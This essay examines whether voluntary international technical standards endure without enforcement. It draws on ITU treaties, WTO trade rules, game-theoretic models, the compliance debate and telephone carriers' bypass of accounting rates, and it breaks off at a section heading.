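# Do voluntary international technical standards last without enforcement? The telecommunications record and frontier AI safety

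## What is a non-binding international technical standard, and when does one count as lasting?

A technical standard is a published document that sets out how to make, measure or operate something, in terms general enough for many people to use it repeatedly. The usual formal definition comes from a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and is reproduced in the entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary. Under this definition, a standard's makers must have reached consensus on it and a recognised body must have approved it. An early edition of the guide (ISO, 1976) mentions quality, performance, safety, dimensions, terminology, test methods, packaging and labelling as possible contents, and adds that some technical specifications go by other names, such as "recommendation".

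A non-binding standard is one that no state or firm has a legal duty to follow. The World Trade Organization (WTO, 2017), which administers the main treaties on trade between states, distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which are mandatory. If an imported kettle fails a technical regulation, the authorities keep it out of the shops, but a standard alone doesn't give them that power. The world's telephone networks rely on thousands of non-binding standards, and governments and companies have begun to write them for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of these standards remain influential for decades while others lose their influence within a few years, and telephony has a long record of both.

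The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the oldest international standards body, is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies also take part. Drake (1992), in *Global Private Networks and International Public Institutions*, traces it to the International Telegraph Union, which twenty continental European governments founded in Paris in 1865. The ITU calls its non-binding standards Recommendations. An assembly meets every four years to choose topics, and study groups then write Recommendations on them, as ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2022) explains. ISO and the IEC bring together national standards bodies. Their joint committee on information technology sends its drafts to those bodies for a vote, and ISO/IEC (1994) set the threshold for publication at 75% of the votes cast. The ITU, ISO and the IEC prepare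 standards together in some areas of information technology, according to ITU's *World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly Proceedings* (2013). The Internet Engineering Task Force has no national delegations. Engineers take part as individuals, and it publishes the internet's protocols as numbered documents that anyone may read and use.

### The ITU's treaties and its Recommendations

The ITU shows where binding law stops, because it issues both binding and non-binding texts. Article 4 of its Constitution lists three legal instruments: the Constitution itself, the Convention that complements it, and the Administrative Regulations, which rank below both and bind all member states. The Administrative Regulations consist of the International Telecommunication Regulations and the Radio Regulations. Article 6 requires each state to obey all three instruments and to make the companies it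 authorises to run international services obey them too. Recommendations are not on the list. They rank below the three instruments and are very detailed. Drake describes them as the technical rules that put the broader principles of the treaties into practice, covering equipment, operating procedures, and tariffs and accounts.

Even the binding rules depend a good deal on consent. Under Article 54, a revision of the Regulations takes effect only for states that accept it, though it applies provisionally to states that signed it without objecting. This helps to explain why an ITU expert group, in its final report to the 2026 Council, counts two versions of the telecommunication regulations, from 1988 and 2012.

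The ITU's *International Telecommunication Regulations* (1989), a treaty agreed at a conference in Melbourne in December 1988, refers to Recommendations many times. Under Article 1.4, a reference to a Recommendation does not give it the legal status of the Regulations. Under Article 1.6, national telecommunication administrations, and the private operators that stand in for them in some countries, "should" follow the relevant Recommendations "to the greatest extent practicable". The ITU's 2012 version keeps both provisions almost word for word.

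Article 9 of the 1988 Regulations goes further. States may allow particular operators, organisations or persons to make special arrangements with counterparts abroad, on matters that do not concern the membership in general, and to settle the financial, technical and operating conditions among themselves. These arrangements should avoid technical harm to the networks of third countries. Under Article 9.2, states are only asked to encourage the parties, "where appropriate", to take the Recommendations into account. A bilateral deal on terms very different from the general ones could therefore be lawful, which is relevant to how carriers later got round the rules for sharing telephone revenue.

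Article 56 of the ITU Constitution covers disputes between states about the interpretation or application of the Constitution, the Convention and the Administrative Regulations. It does not mention Recommendations. The states may negotiate, use diplomatic channels or agree on another method, and if they adopt none of these, either may turn to arbitration under Article 41 of the Convention. A separate Optional Protocol makes settlement compulsory, but only between states that have joined it. A state could perhaps present a complaint about a Recommendation as a dispute over Article 1.6 of the Regulations, since that article is part of a treaty. The claim would have little chance of success, because an arbitrator would have to find a breach of a duty worded in terms of "should" and "practicable".

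### How a voluntary standard acquires force from outside

Although the ITU has no tribunal, other institutions can adopt a standard and attach consequences to it, most clearly through national law. The ITU describes its Recommendations as non-mandatory until states adopt them in their national laws. Once a legislature or regulator writes a Recommendation into a licence condition, a company that departs from it answers to that country's regulator and courts, but the condition does not bind companies elsewhere.

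A government can also use its purchasing power. If a ministry requires a standard in the specification for a new network, a supplier who prefers another design loses the sale, though it can still legally offer that design to other buyers. Private buyers do the same by contract. If two companies write a standard into their agreement, departing from it is a breach, and a court can award damages even though the standard itself is voluntary. The contract binds only the parties, but if every large buyer uses the same clause, the effect may come close to a general rule.

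Trade law is a less direct route, and the only one of the four that works between states. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, if a government decides it needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, it must use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the regulation. It may decline if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Article 2.5 gives governments a further reason to use the standard. A regulation that follows it and pursues one of the aims listed in the agreement, such as safety, health or national security, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and anyone who objects must rebut that presumption. Article 5.4 imposes a similar duty to use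 international standards in the procedures by which governments check that products conform.

A dispute over sardines showed the effect this can have. A 1989 European Communities regulation stopped Peruvian exporters from selling their fish as "sardines". The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of voluntary international food standards, listed the Peruvian species among those that traders may sell under that name. Peru complained to the WTO in March 2001, and *Trade Description of Sardines*, a case summary by the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), describes what followed. In May 2002 a panel found the regulation inconsistent with Article 2.4 because the European Communities had not used the Codex standard as a basis for it. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld that conclusion in September. It also confirmed that Article 2.4 applies to regulations that predate the agreement,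 if they are still in force.

The panel had required the Europeans to prove that the Codex standard was unsuitable for their purposes. The Appellate Body reversed this and put the burden of proof on the complainant, but it found that Peru had shown the standard to be effective and appropriate. The two sides settled in July 2003, more than two years after the complaint.

So a voluntary standard did defeat a binding regulation, but Article 2.4 restrains only governments that regulate. It places no obligation on private firms or on a government that leaves a subject unregulated. The agreement also covers only products, so it doesn't apply to the price that two telephone carriers agree on for handling a call. Article 1.4 excludes purchasing specifications that public bodies write for their own needs, which are covered by a separate agreement on government procurement.

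### Measuring whether a standard lasts

The share of activity that conforms to a standard is a better measure of its success than its age, because a standard can stay in a catalogue long after everyone has stopped using it. This share is measured at successive dates, out of all the activity the standard was meant to govern, such as all telephone calls between two countries. A standard is durable for as long as most of that activity conforms and its requirements are no weaker than they were at the start. "Most" is a convention, and a stricter observer might want 80 or 90%, but the exact threshold matters less than choosing it before looking at the results.

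The measured rate of compliance with a standard depends heavily on which activity is counted. Suppose that two countries exchange 100 million minutes of calls a year over their public networks, all on the standard terms. Ten years later, the public networks still carry 100 million minutes on those terms, but another 300 million travel over private lines to which the terms do not apply. Compliance is still 100% on the public networks, but it has fallen to 25% of all calls, measured in minutes.

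Disuse should not count against a standard once its technology is obsolete. The ITU's catalogue still includes Recommendations on dial-up modems. If manufacturers followed one of them until customers stopped using dial-up, it served its purpose, and its disuse today is not evidence that voluntary rules are weak.

A standard that faces real pressure can meet any of five fates, and each leaves a sign that an outsider can look for.

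| Fate | What happens | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | States and firms keep to the text | Tests, audits or traffic records show that most of the activity conforms, year after year |
| Ignored | They continue the activity that the standard governs and depart from the text | The activity stays within the standard's scope, but checks find departures |
| Bypassed | They obtain the same thing by a route to which the standard does not apply, while it stays formally in force | The governed route loses share while total volume holds steady or grows |
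| Split into rivals | Groups of states or firms adopt incompatible specifications for the same function | Manufacturers sell converters, or different models for different countries |
| Weakened by revision | The standards body changes the text so that it demands less | A later edition has looser limits, more exceptions, or "should" where "shall" used to stand |

These can overlap. Widespread bypass may push a standards body to loosen the text, and compliance figures then improve because the standard is weaker. The measure therefore has to cover the wording as well as the conduct. Changes to the wording are at least easy to trace. An ITU list (2011) dates Recommendation D.140, on the principles for the rates that carriers charge one another, to 1992, with revisions in 1995 and 1998. The dates don't show whether the ITU weakened, tightened or merely updated the text, so somebody has to compare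 the editions to find out.

None of the fates is good or bad in itself. A bypass shows that a standard no longer governs an activity, but if the standard kept prices high, bypassing it may have benefited callers.

### How often carriers followed the Recommendations

In Drake's judgement, most administrations usually complied with ITU Recommendations, even though these were voluntary. He gave no count, and he made the remark in passing, in a seminar paper that he marked as a first working draft and asked readers not to cite or quote, so it is only an informed opinion. The ITU makes the same claim about its own work. On one web page it describes the level of compliance as high, and on another it says Recommendations are generally complied with because of their quality and because they guarantee that networks can connect. The ITU has an interest in the claim and offers no figures for it either.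 The two pages also give different totals for the Recommendations in force, over 6,000 on one and over 4,000 on the other.

Still, the judgement is probably right for the period Drake had in mind, because the world's telephone networks are unlikely to have connected as well as they did if administrations had routinely disregarded the specifications for connecting them. But his base rate describes how administrations treated rules that they had designed themselves and that suited them. Most of these administrations were state monopolies. Drake says that the system protected their control of their home markets, and that by the late 1980s pressure from large corporate users and the spread of liberal ideas about telecommunications had transformed it.

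Drake's sentence also generalizes about very different documents. The ITU's series run from optical transmission and protection against interference to tariff and accounting principles. A carrier's calls may fail if it disregards a signalling specification, but it may make more money by disregarding a tariff principle. Drake's sentence would still be true if nearly all the transmission standards held and a handful of tariff principles did not.

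## Why would anyone follow a standard that nobody can enforce?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show why a carrier has more reason to follow a signalling specification than a tariff principle. The games below use invented numbers, called payoffs, for how well each side does. Only the comparisons between them matter.

### When both sides want to match

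Two countries want to connect their networks, and each has developed its own design. The networks connect only if both countries use the same design, and neither country gains anything otherwise. Both benefit from sharing a design, but the country whose design they use benefits more.

| | B uses A's design | B uses B's design |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's design** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
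| **A uses B's design** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

Suppose that both have adopted A's design. B would have preferred its own, but if B switches alone its payoff drops from 2 to 0, and A would lose even more by switching, so neither leaves. In a coordination problem like this one, each party wants to do what the others do, so an agreed standard stays in place without enforcement. Game theorists call a stable outcome like this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

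B's design would be just as stable, though, which is why countries fight over the choice. The winner's extra point could stand for factories that already make the design, patents on it, or a head start in selling equipment abroad. Often the two designs differ too much for engineers to combine them.

Holding out can be rational even though a mismatch is the worst result for both. Suppose the standard will be in use for twenty years, and a gain counts the same whenever it comes. If B accepts A's design at once, it gets 2 a year, or 40 in all. If B refuses for six years and A then gives way, B gets nothing for six years and 3 a year for fourteen, or 42 in all. A seventh year of refusal would reduce the total to 39. If the standard will last forty years, B can refuse for thirteen and still come out ahead, provided A then gives way. The same calculation applies to A, so the two may spend years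 unconnected, each waiting for the other to yield.

A country that needs the connection less can wait longer. If a large home market gives country A a benefit of 1.5 a year even when the two countries' standards don't match, A can hold out for thirteen of the twenty years and country B for six, so B would do well to concede early.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner put this kind of conflict at the centre of *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). In his account, states in this field mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. They seldom got stuck at outcomes that everyone could improve on. Both matched outcomes in the game lie on that frontier. He found little conflict where states only wanted to avoid a result that was bad for all of them, as with telecommunications before the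 1980s and the radio spectrum before the 1970s. New technologies then changed who had power and who stood to gain. Conflict grew in both fields, and the results depended mostly on relative bargaining power. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), where states also disagreed about basic principles, the stronger ones did as they pleased without needing an agreement, and no international regime developed.

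Krasner's view of early telecommunications as mere coordination is probably too simple. In Drake's account, each administration wanted formal commitments that the others would not act alone against its interests. A country that only wanted to match its neighbours would not need that assurance. The old system required consent from the administrations at both ends of a route, so either could block a change that hurt it. Drake contrasts the resulting century of stability with the repeated breakdowns of cooperation over trade. Some of that stability may have come from these vetoes rather than from a lack of temptation to break the rules.

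### When each side gains by cheating

Now take two countries that agree to cut their tariffs. If both comply, each gets 3. If one keeps its tariff while the other complies, the cheat gets 5 and its partner gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1.

Each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. In a single round, both therefore cheat and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had complied. This game, the prisoner's dilemma, is a defection problem, in which each party gains by breaking a rule that it wants the others to keep.

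The agreement can survive if the interaction is repeated, because a country that cheats today may lose its partner's cooperation tomorrow. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. An interest rate of 5% per round corresponds to a *d* of about 0.95. The factor is lower for a government that thinks only of the next election, or for a firm that may soon leave the market.

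Suppose each country complies until the other cheats, and from then on cheats for ever. The two courses are then worth:

- complying: 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*)
- cheating: 5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) shows that complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, that is, when *d* is at least 0.5.

This calculation assumes that the partner notices the cheating at once and responds in the next round. If the cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, the cheat collects 5 twice before its payoff falls to 1. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*², so the discount factor *d* must be at least about 0.71. In general, if the cheat collects 5 for *k* rounds, *d* raised to the power *k* must be at least 0.5. For five rounds, *d* must be at least about 0.87. If the parties are very patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, cheating leaves the cheat no better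 off even if it goes unnoticed for thirteen rounds.

Permanent retaliation is a crude threat, and partners may prefer to forgive. But one round of retaliation never deters cheating in this game, because the cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 later, when it counts for less. Two rounds are enough if *d* + *d*² is at least 1, which means *d* must be at least about 0.62.

This game has no tribunal, but the standard is still enforced in the sense that someone other than the violator imposes a penalty. The victim does so by withdrawing cooperation, and it must first know that its partner has cheated. Dai, who studies how treaty regimes gather information, notes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has shaped most research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. On that view, institutions help by supplying information about compliance, so that members can retaliate or a cheat's reputation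 can suffer. An inspectorate like the one that serves the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes *k* smaller in the formula.

The coordination game needs no inspectors, since a mismatch is obvious when the equipment fails to connect. That failure also causes a loss that nobody has to decide to impose.

### Which standards pose which problem?

*International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) sorts standards by the kind of externality they address. An externality is an effect of someone's conduct on other people that the person has no reason to take into account. Pollution is the traditional example, and standards that limit it have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Network externalities, which arise when each new user of a system makes it more useful to the rest, produce coordination problems. The paper also separates externalities that come from physical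 things or technology from those that arise when governments make public policy. Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of situation, which typically call for different forms of governance.

The same body can issue standards of all four kinds. A specification for signalling between exchanges is close to the coordination type, because a carrier that uses it makes everyone else's network more useful. A principle for setting tariffs looks more like the type where a country may gain by departing from the standard while its neighbours comply. Both appear as numbered ITU Recommendations with the same legal status, so readers can't tell from the label which problem a standard addresses.

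The choice of a non-binding form isn't informative by itself either. Soft law covers commitments that are vaguer than a treaty, less binding, or without an outside body to interpret them. It has practical advantages, since governments can agree on it sooner, give up less sovereignty and leave room for what they do not yet know. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, add that a binding text would not improve compliance in a simple coordination game, so states may choose soft law merely to avoid the modest burden of making a treaty. They regard this as the least important of their four explanations for soft law, which is a reason not to treat every voluntary standard as a harmless agreement to do things the same way.

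### When two parties leave together

An international standard usually has dozens of members, and two of them may find terms that suit them both better than the common ones. They leave the standard when together they would gain more from those terms than they would lose by leaving.

Suppose the private terms are worth 4 to the pair, and connection to everyone who still uses the standard is worth 6. If leaving cuts off that connection, the pair would end up 2 worse off and will stay. If they can leave and keep the connection, they gain the whole 4. The standard's text and the private terms are the same in both cases, so the different outcome is due entirely to whether the pair can stay connected. Even partial connection may be enough, because if the pair keeps just over a third of its value, they lose less than 4 and are better off leaving.

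The loss from leaving also shrinks as others leave. If a third of the other members have already left separately, connection through the common standard is worth only 4 to the pair, and any further departures make the pair better off leaving. A standard could therefore lose members slowly at first and then very fast.

Retaliation works poorly here, partly because both partners in a side deal gain from it and the losers are outside the deal. In the tariff game, the victim is the cheat's own partner, which has both the motive and the means to respond. The old telephone rule that both ends had to consent protected an administration from being undercut by its partner, but two administrations that wanted the same change could easily satisfy it. An outsider that retaliates may also hit the wrong target. Ronald Mitchell, a scholar of environmental treaties, argued that breaking a treaty in response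 to a breach harms members that have complied all along and may not hurt the offender enough to change its conduct.

The two carriers also ignore effects on anyone else when deciding whether to leave. If they have 4 to gain, they will leave whether this makes other carriers lose 10 or their customers gain 10.

Lawyers can find a way around a rule that remains in force. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes a case under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty before the WTO, which prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers pressed the Nixon administration for protection from Japanese steel, its lawyers invented the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which private Japanese producers agreed to limit their sales in the United States. The government imposed no official quota, though the producers may well have expected one if they refused.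 The paper does not settle whether this broke the treaty, and offers it as an example of conduct that follows the letter of an obligation but leaves its spirit open to dispute.

### Does a good compliance record make enforcement unnecessary?

In all three games, compliance results from a calculation. Chayes and Chayes doubt that this is the most useful starting point. They argue that nobody can measure the general level of compliance with treaties, because it is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They therefore assume that states tend to comply, and give three reasons. Officials have limited time, so they follow an established rule instead of recalculating every year whether it is worth following. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests and need not join the ones that don't.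 And governments, like people, feel obliged to obey the law.

The third ground is weaker for a non-binding Recommendation, but the first two still apply. Engineers who have built a network to a specification have little reason to reconsider that choice.

When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes think the violation is seldom deliberate. More often the text is ambiguous, the state is unable to do what it promised, or the necessary economic and social changes take time. They cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. Experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help, and the threat of a penalty would not have given them the data.

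Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty can work without perfect compliance. Drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour above the speed limit, and the police mostly accept it. A treaty can survive similar deviation as long as the parties keep its central bargain.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good and that enforcement has usually played little part in it, but they dispute that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a district that has not. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, so a high compliance rate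 may only show that they avoid promising anything difficult.

To control for difficulty, Downs and colleagues propose measuring the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their model uses two countries with tariffs of 100% and a discount factor of 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general pattern is the same as in the simpler game above.

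The two sides read the Montreal Protocol differently. Chayes and Chayes take it as evidence that states which fail to report may need help more than punishment. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification, and cite economists who found that the treaty mainly codified what polluters were already prepared to do. Both readings could be correct, since one is about reporting and the other about emissions. A footnote in *On Compliance* gives an even plainer example of how compliance rates can mislead. Members of the international whaling treaty kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

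Downs and colleagues support their case with treaties that required a lot. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. By one historian's account, American officials missed most of Japan's violations and did little about those they knew of. In trade, they argue, deeper commitments came with stronger enforcement. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. The WTO, which replaced GATT in 1995, adopts rulings automatically unless every member objects.

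Their example of oil tankers is the hardest to assign to either side. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran from about three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater out of the oil tanks. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Port officials could see whether a ship had the tanks, which supports those who emphasise transparency. They could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and this supports those who emphasise punishment. Because detection and penalties improved together, we can't tell from this case how much either would have achieved alone.

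Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if defection problems are rarer in regulation than game theorists suppose. They also believe that new technology, changing prices, domestic political change and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Extra enforcement could also do harm. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite some evidence from private contracts that outside sanctions crowd out the parties' own willingness to cooperate, and explore whether the same could happen between states.

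Downs and colleagues have the better argument on the central point, because a compliance rate means little unless one knows what the rule required. But their measure of depth, which is how far an agreement moves a country from what it would otherwise have done, needs adjusting for technical standards. A country that scraps its own design and adopts a neighbour's has moved a long way, yet it has no reason to cheat once the new equipment is in place. This is not an objection to Downs and colleagues, who limit their claim to agreements that restrain harmful conduct, such as tariffs or pollution. For standards in general, it is more useful to measure what a party could gain by leaving after the others have complied.

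### Three predictions

The games and the dispute together yield three predictions that actual standards can confirm or refute.

1. Standards that solve a coordination problem should fail before adoption, if they fail at all. Countries may never agree on a design, as happened with colour television, but once they share one they should keep to it without inspectors or penalties. Widespread departures from a shared design that still served its users, by parties that lost their connection as a result, would count against this.

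2. Standards that solve a defection problem should last only where members can detect cheating quickly and respond to it, and they should need more of both as their requirements become stricter. A demanding standard that most members followed for decades, with no monitoring and no cost for breaking it, would be strong evidence for Chayes and Chayes.

3. When two parties can leave a standard and keep their connection to everyone else, a bypass should follow once their private gain is large enough. Pairs with the most to gain should go first, while compliance on the official route may stay high, as telephone carriers' bypass of the revenue-sharing rules can test. The prediction fails if such pairs had a cheap way out and a large gain in view, knew about both, and stayed.

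## How did carriers get round the international rules for sharing telephone revenue?

The rules for sharing telephone revenue descend from the telegraph. In the telegraph's early years, European governments inspected and taxed messages at every border, and some companies built stations that straddled the border. A clerk in the German wing took down a telegram for France, carried it through customs in the middle of the building and handed it to the French company on the other side. *The international telecommunications regime* (Cowhey, 1990) describes these stations and the agreement that replaced them, which let messages cross borders without interruption and also kept competitors out of each country's profitable monopoly.

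Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony agreed in 1850 to share the charge for each telegram, according to Drake. The twenty governments that founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 adopted a common method for dividing telegram charges. *International Accounting Rate Reform in Telecommunications*, an article in the *Pakistan Development Review*, describes the telephone system's accounting rate as a modified version of that method.

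### How two monopolies split a call

Under this system of joint provision, the sending carrier took a call to a notional midpoint, and the receiving carrier took it from there to the person at the other end. *Liberalization and Reform of International Telecommunication Settlement Arrangements* (Stern and Kelly, 1997) describes the three prices involved. The two carriers agreed on an accounting rate, the per-minute price for handling the call jointly. The sending carrier paid the receiving carrier a share of that rate, normally half, known as the settlement rate. Each country separately set its own collection charge, the price the caller paid.

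Suppose the carriers of countries A and B agree on an accounting rate of $1.00 a minute, so the settlement rate is $0.50. In one year A's customers make 30 million minutes of calls to B, and B's customers make 10 million minutes of calls to A. A's carrier owes $15 million and B's owes $5 million, so A's carrier pays the difference, $10 million. In practice the carriers apply the settlement rate only to the 20 million minutes by which A's traffic exceeds B's.

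The ITU's Recommendations allowed carriers to agree on unequal shares where their costs differed, but Stern and Kelly report that in practice they split the accounting rate 50/50. Cowhey lists three rules that went with the split. The accounting rate stayed the same whichever route a call took, so a carrier couldn't save money by sending its Frankfurt calls through Brussels. Carriers were to keep prices low and related to cost, though they could use profits from one service to support another. And nobody who leased a telephone circuit could resell its spare capacity, which prevented the telephone equivalent of charter airlines.

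### Why the system lasted for a century

Drake's explanation is the rule of mutual consent, which let the administration at either end of a route block a change. Cowhey puts more weight on money. In his account, the international rules reinforced domestic monopolies and cartels between pairs of countries, and the officials and engineers who ran the system sincerely believed that national monopolies were the best way to provide telephone service. In one case he cites, companies made as much as $700,000 in profit leasing an international circuit that cost $53,000 to provide. He concludes from the companies' internal planning documents that most national telephone administrations earned at least 35 to 40% a year on international services.

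These figures are hard to reconcile with Krasner's view that telecommunications before the 1980s was a coordination problem with little conflict. The carriers wanted to match each other's arrangements, but they also shared an interest in keeping others out. AT&T, the dominant American company, did not regard the ITU as a cartel, because the ITU set no prices. Each pair of carriers did set its own prices, but the ITU's rules made those prices hard for anyone else to undercut.

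Although the ITU had no court, ignoring its rules had consequences. In 1892 private firms still owned about 90% of the world's submarine telegraph cable. According to Drake, governments made these firms comply by writing the international rules into their licences and denying economic benefits to those that refused. The United States stayed out of the telegraph union, but American companies had to accept its terms because they needed to pass their messages to foreign systems. Administrations also used the rules against their own customers. If a multinational company asked for something the treaties did not mention, an administration could refuse by saying it had to comply with the Recommendations, even though these were voluntary.

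According to Stern and Kelly, the accounting-rate system generally worked well while each country had a single international carrier and traffic was not too unbalanced. It was cheap to run because carriers only had to count minutes, and for a long time this convenience outweighed the drawbacks of a moderate imbalance.

The imbalance then grew much larger. Callers in the United States paid lower prices than callers in most other countries, were used to unmetered calls, and included many immigrants with relatives abroad. In 1975 Americans made 51 million more minutes of international calls than they received. By 1995 the difference was 8.6 billion minutes, and American carriers paid out $5.1 billion more in settlements than they received. Between 1990 and 1995 they negotiated their average accounting rate down by 43%, but their annual deficit still rose by $3.3 billion.

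### Permission to make other arrangements

Governments have had the right to make special arrangements since the system began. Drake finds it in the 1865 convention, which let them agree on separate terms for matters that did not interest the membership in general. They later used this right to try out telex, automatic switching and leased circuits before common standards were ready. Separate terms did not necessarily weaken the common ones. Stern and Kelly report that for nearly forty years the countries of the British Commonwealth ran their own schemes for sharing revenue or costs, while still settling with everyone else through accounting rates.

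By the 1980s, large companies wanted much more freedom. They had found that they could rent international circuits in bulk at a flat rate and use computers to run their own networks over them. Some administrations tried to make the 1988 Regulations protect their monopolies and extend them to new services. Corporate users campaigned against this, and the conference in Melbourne instead widened the old exemption, which became Article 9. Mali's delegation signed the Regulations but formally dissociated itself, in a statement the ITU printed with them, from any action that led to deregulation.

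Recommendation D.1, which governs leased lines, was still an obstacle. Under its older version, a customer could use a leased line only for communications about its own business and could connect the line to the public telephone network at only one end. The ITU approved a new version, *General principles for the lease of international (continental and intercontinental) private telecommunication circuits and networks* (1991), on 15 July 1991. The new version allowed connection at both ends if the two countries agreed and their national laws permitted it.

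That second connection made a leased line a substitute for the international telephone service. With one connection, a bank's staff in New York could use the bank's private line to reach the public network in London. With connections at both ends, a reseller could collect calls from anyone in New York and deliver them to anyone in London. The reseller profited by charging by the minute while paying a fixed rent. If a circuit with thirty voice channels rents for $30,000 a month and each channel carries 10,000 minutes a month, the circuit costs the reseller 10 cents a minute, plus the cost of delivering calls locally, compared with a settlement rate of 50 cents.

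### Simple resale, refile, call-back and internet telephony

Companies called this use of leased lines international simple resale. It avoided the accounting rate altogether but was lawful only if both governments consented. In 1991 the American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and its British counterpart, OFTEL, each allowed simple resale to countries that allowed it in return. By 1997 Canada, Sweden, Finland, Australia and New Zealand had joined them.

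They insisted on reciprocity because they feared one-way bypass. If only country A permits resale, country B's monopoly carrier can rent a line into A and deliver its calls there without paying settlement, while A's carriers still pay B for every minute they send. In the example above, B's 10 million minutes would no longer offset A's 30 million, and A's bill would rise from $10 million to $15 million.

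Carriers used refile to exploit differences between accounting rates. Suppose a carrier in country A pays $0.40 a minute to settle calls directly with country C's carrier, but a carrier in country B offers to take them for $0.25. B's carrier has a lower rate with C's carrier and pays it only $0.15, keeping $0.10. A's carrier saves $0.15 a minute, and C's carrier receives $0.25 less. C's carrier may not notice, because the calls arrive along with B's own traffic. Stern and Kelly give the example of calls between France and the United States that went through the United Kingdom because the two rates on that route added up to less than the direct rate. Avoiding the direct rate was not the only reason for refile, because new carriers without their own circuits to every country also relied on it to reach places where they had few calls.

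Refile without the destination's agreement went against a binding rule. Appendix 1 of the 1988 Regulations, which the Dutch government reproduces in full in ITU's *Internationaal telecommunicatie reglement* (1988), covers carriers that divert traffic to a route the destination has not agreed to. Such a carrier must bear the transit costs and pay the destination the same share as on the agreed route, unless the destination accepts less. A's carrier would then owe C's carrier its usual $0.40 and B's carrier $0.10, more than a direct call would cost. But C's carrier could claim its full share only if it knew where the calls came from.

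Call-back exploited differences in retail prices between countries. A customer in B dialled a number in the United States, let it ring and hung up, which cost nothing because nobody had answered. A computer there recognised the customer's number and rang back with an American dial tone, from which the customer could call anywhere at American prices. If the customer called somebody in A, minutes that would have gone from B to A went from A to B instead.

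If call-back turns 5 million of B's minutes into A's in the earlier example, A sends 35 million minutes and B sends 5 million. The difference grows to 30 million minutes, and A's payment rises from $10 million to $15 million. Calling cards and numbers that connected travellers to an operator at home reversed the flow in the same way. American companies sold these services and call-back, so some of the American deficit came from their own sales.

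B's carrier receives $5 million more in settlements but loses the revenue from calls it no longer sells, which helps explain why governments objected. Suppose it charges its customers $2.00 a minute. Before call-back, it collected $2.00 for each of the 5 million minutes, passed $0.50 to A's carrier and kept $1.50. Afterwards it receives only the $0.50 settlement, so it is $5 million worse off. If its own costs stay the same, B's carrier loses money whenever its retail price exceeds the full accounting rate, which is $1.00 in this example. The loss would be smaller if cheaper calls led people to talk for longer, since each extra minute would bring in another $0.50.

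More than 60 countries prohibited call-back, but Stern and Kelly judged that those countries could do little to prevent it. Most of the sellers were in the United States, beyond their reach.

Internet telephony worked without a private leased line or a favourable accounting rate. Older data networks were too slow for conversation, but newer ones could carry speech in real time as packets of data. The networks at the top level of the internet exchanged no payments, and other data networks paid a flat rate for circuits, so a call sent as data created no per-minute settlement and did not need the telephone carriers' agreement. A national regulator could still prohibit voice services that bypassed the public network, but it faced a dilemma if it also allowed companies to resell data services, because the same network could carry both voice and data.

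| Route | Whose consent it needed | What it avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Simple resale | Both governments | The accounting rate |
| Refile | The transit carrier, and under the treaty the destination carrier, which did not always give it | The higher rate on the direct route |
| Call-back | The caller and a seller abroad, though more than 60 governments banned it | The collection charge at home; the carriers still paid settlements |
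| Internet telephony | No telephone carrier, though national law could prohibit it | The accounting rate |

### How much traffic left the system?

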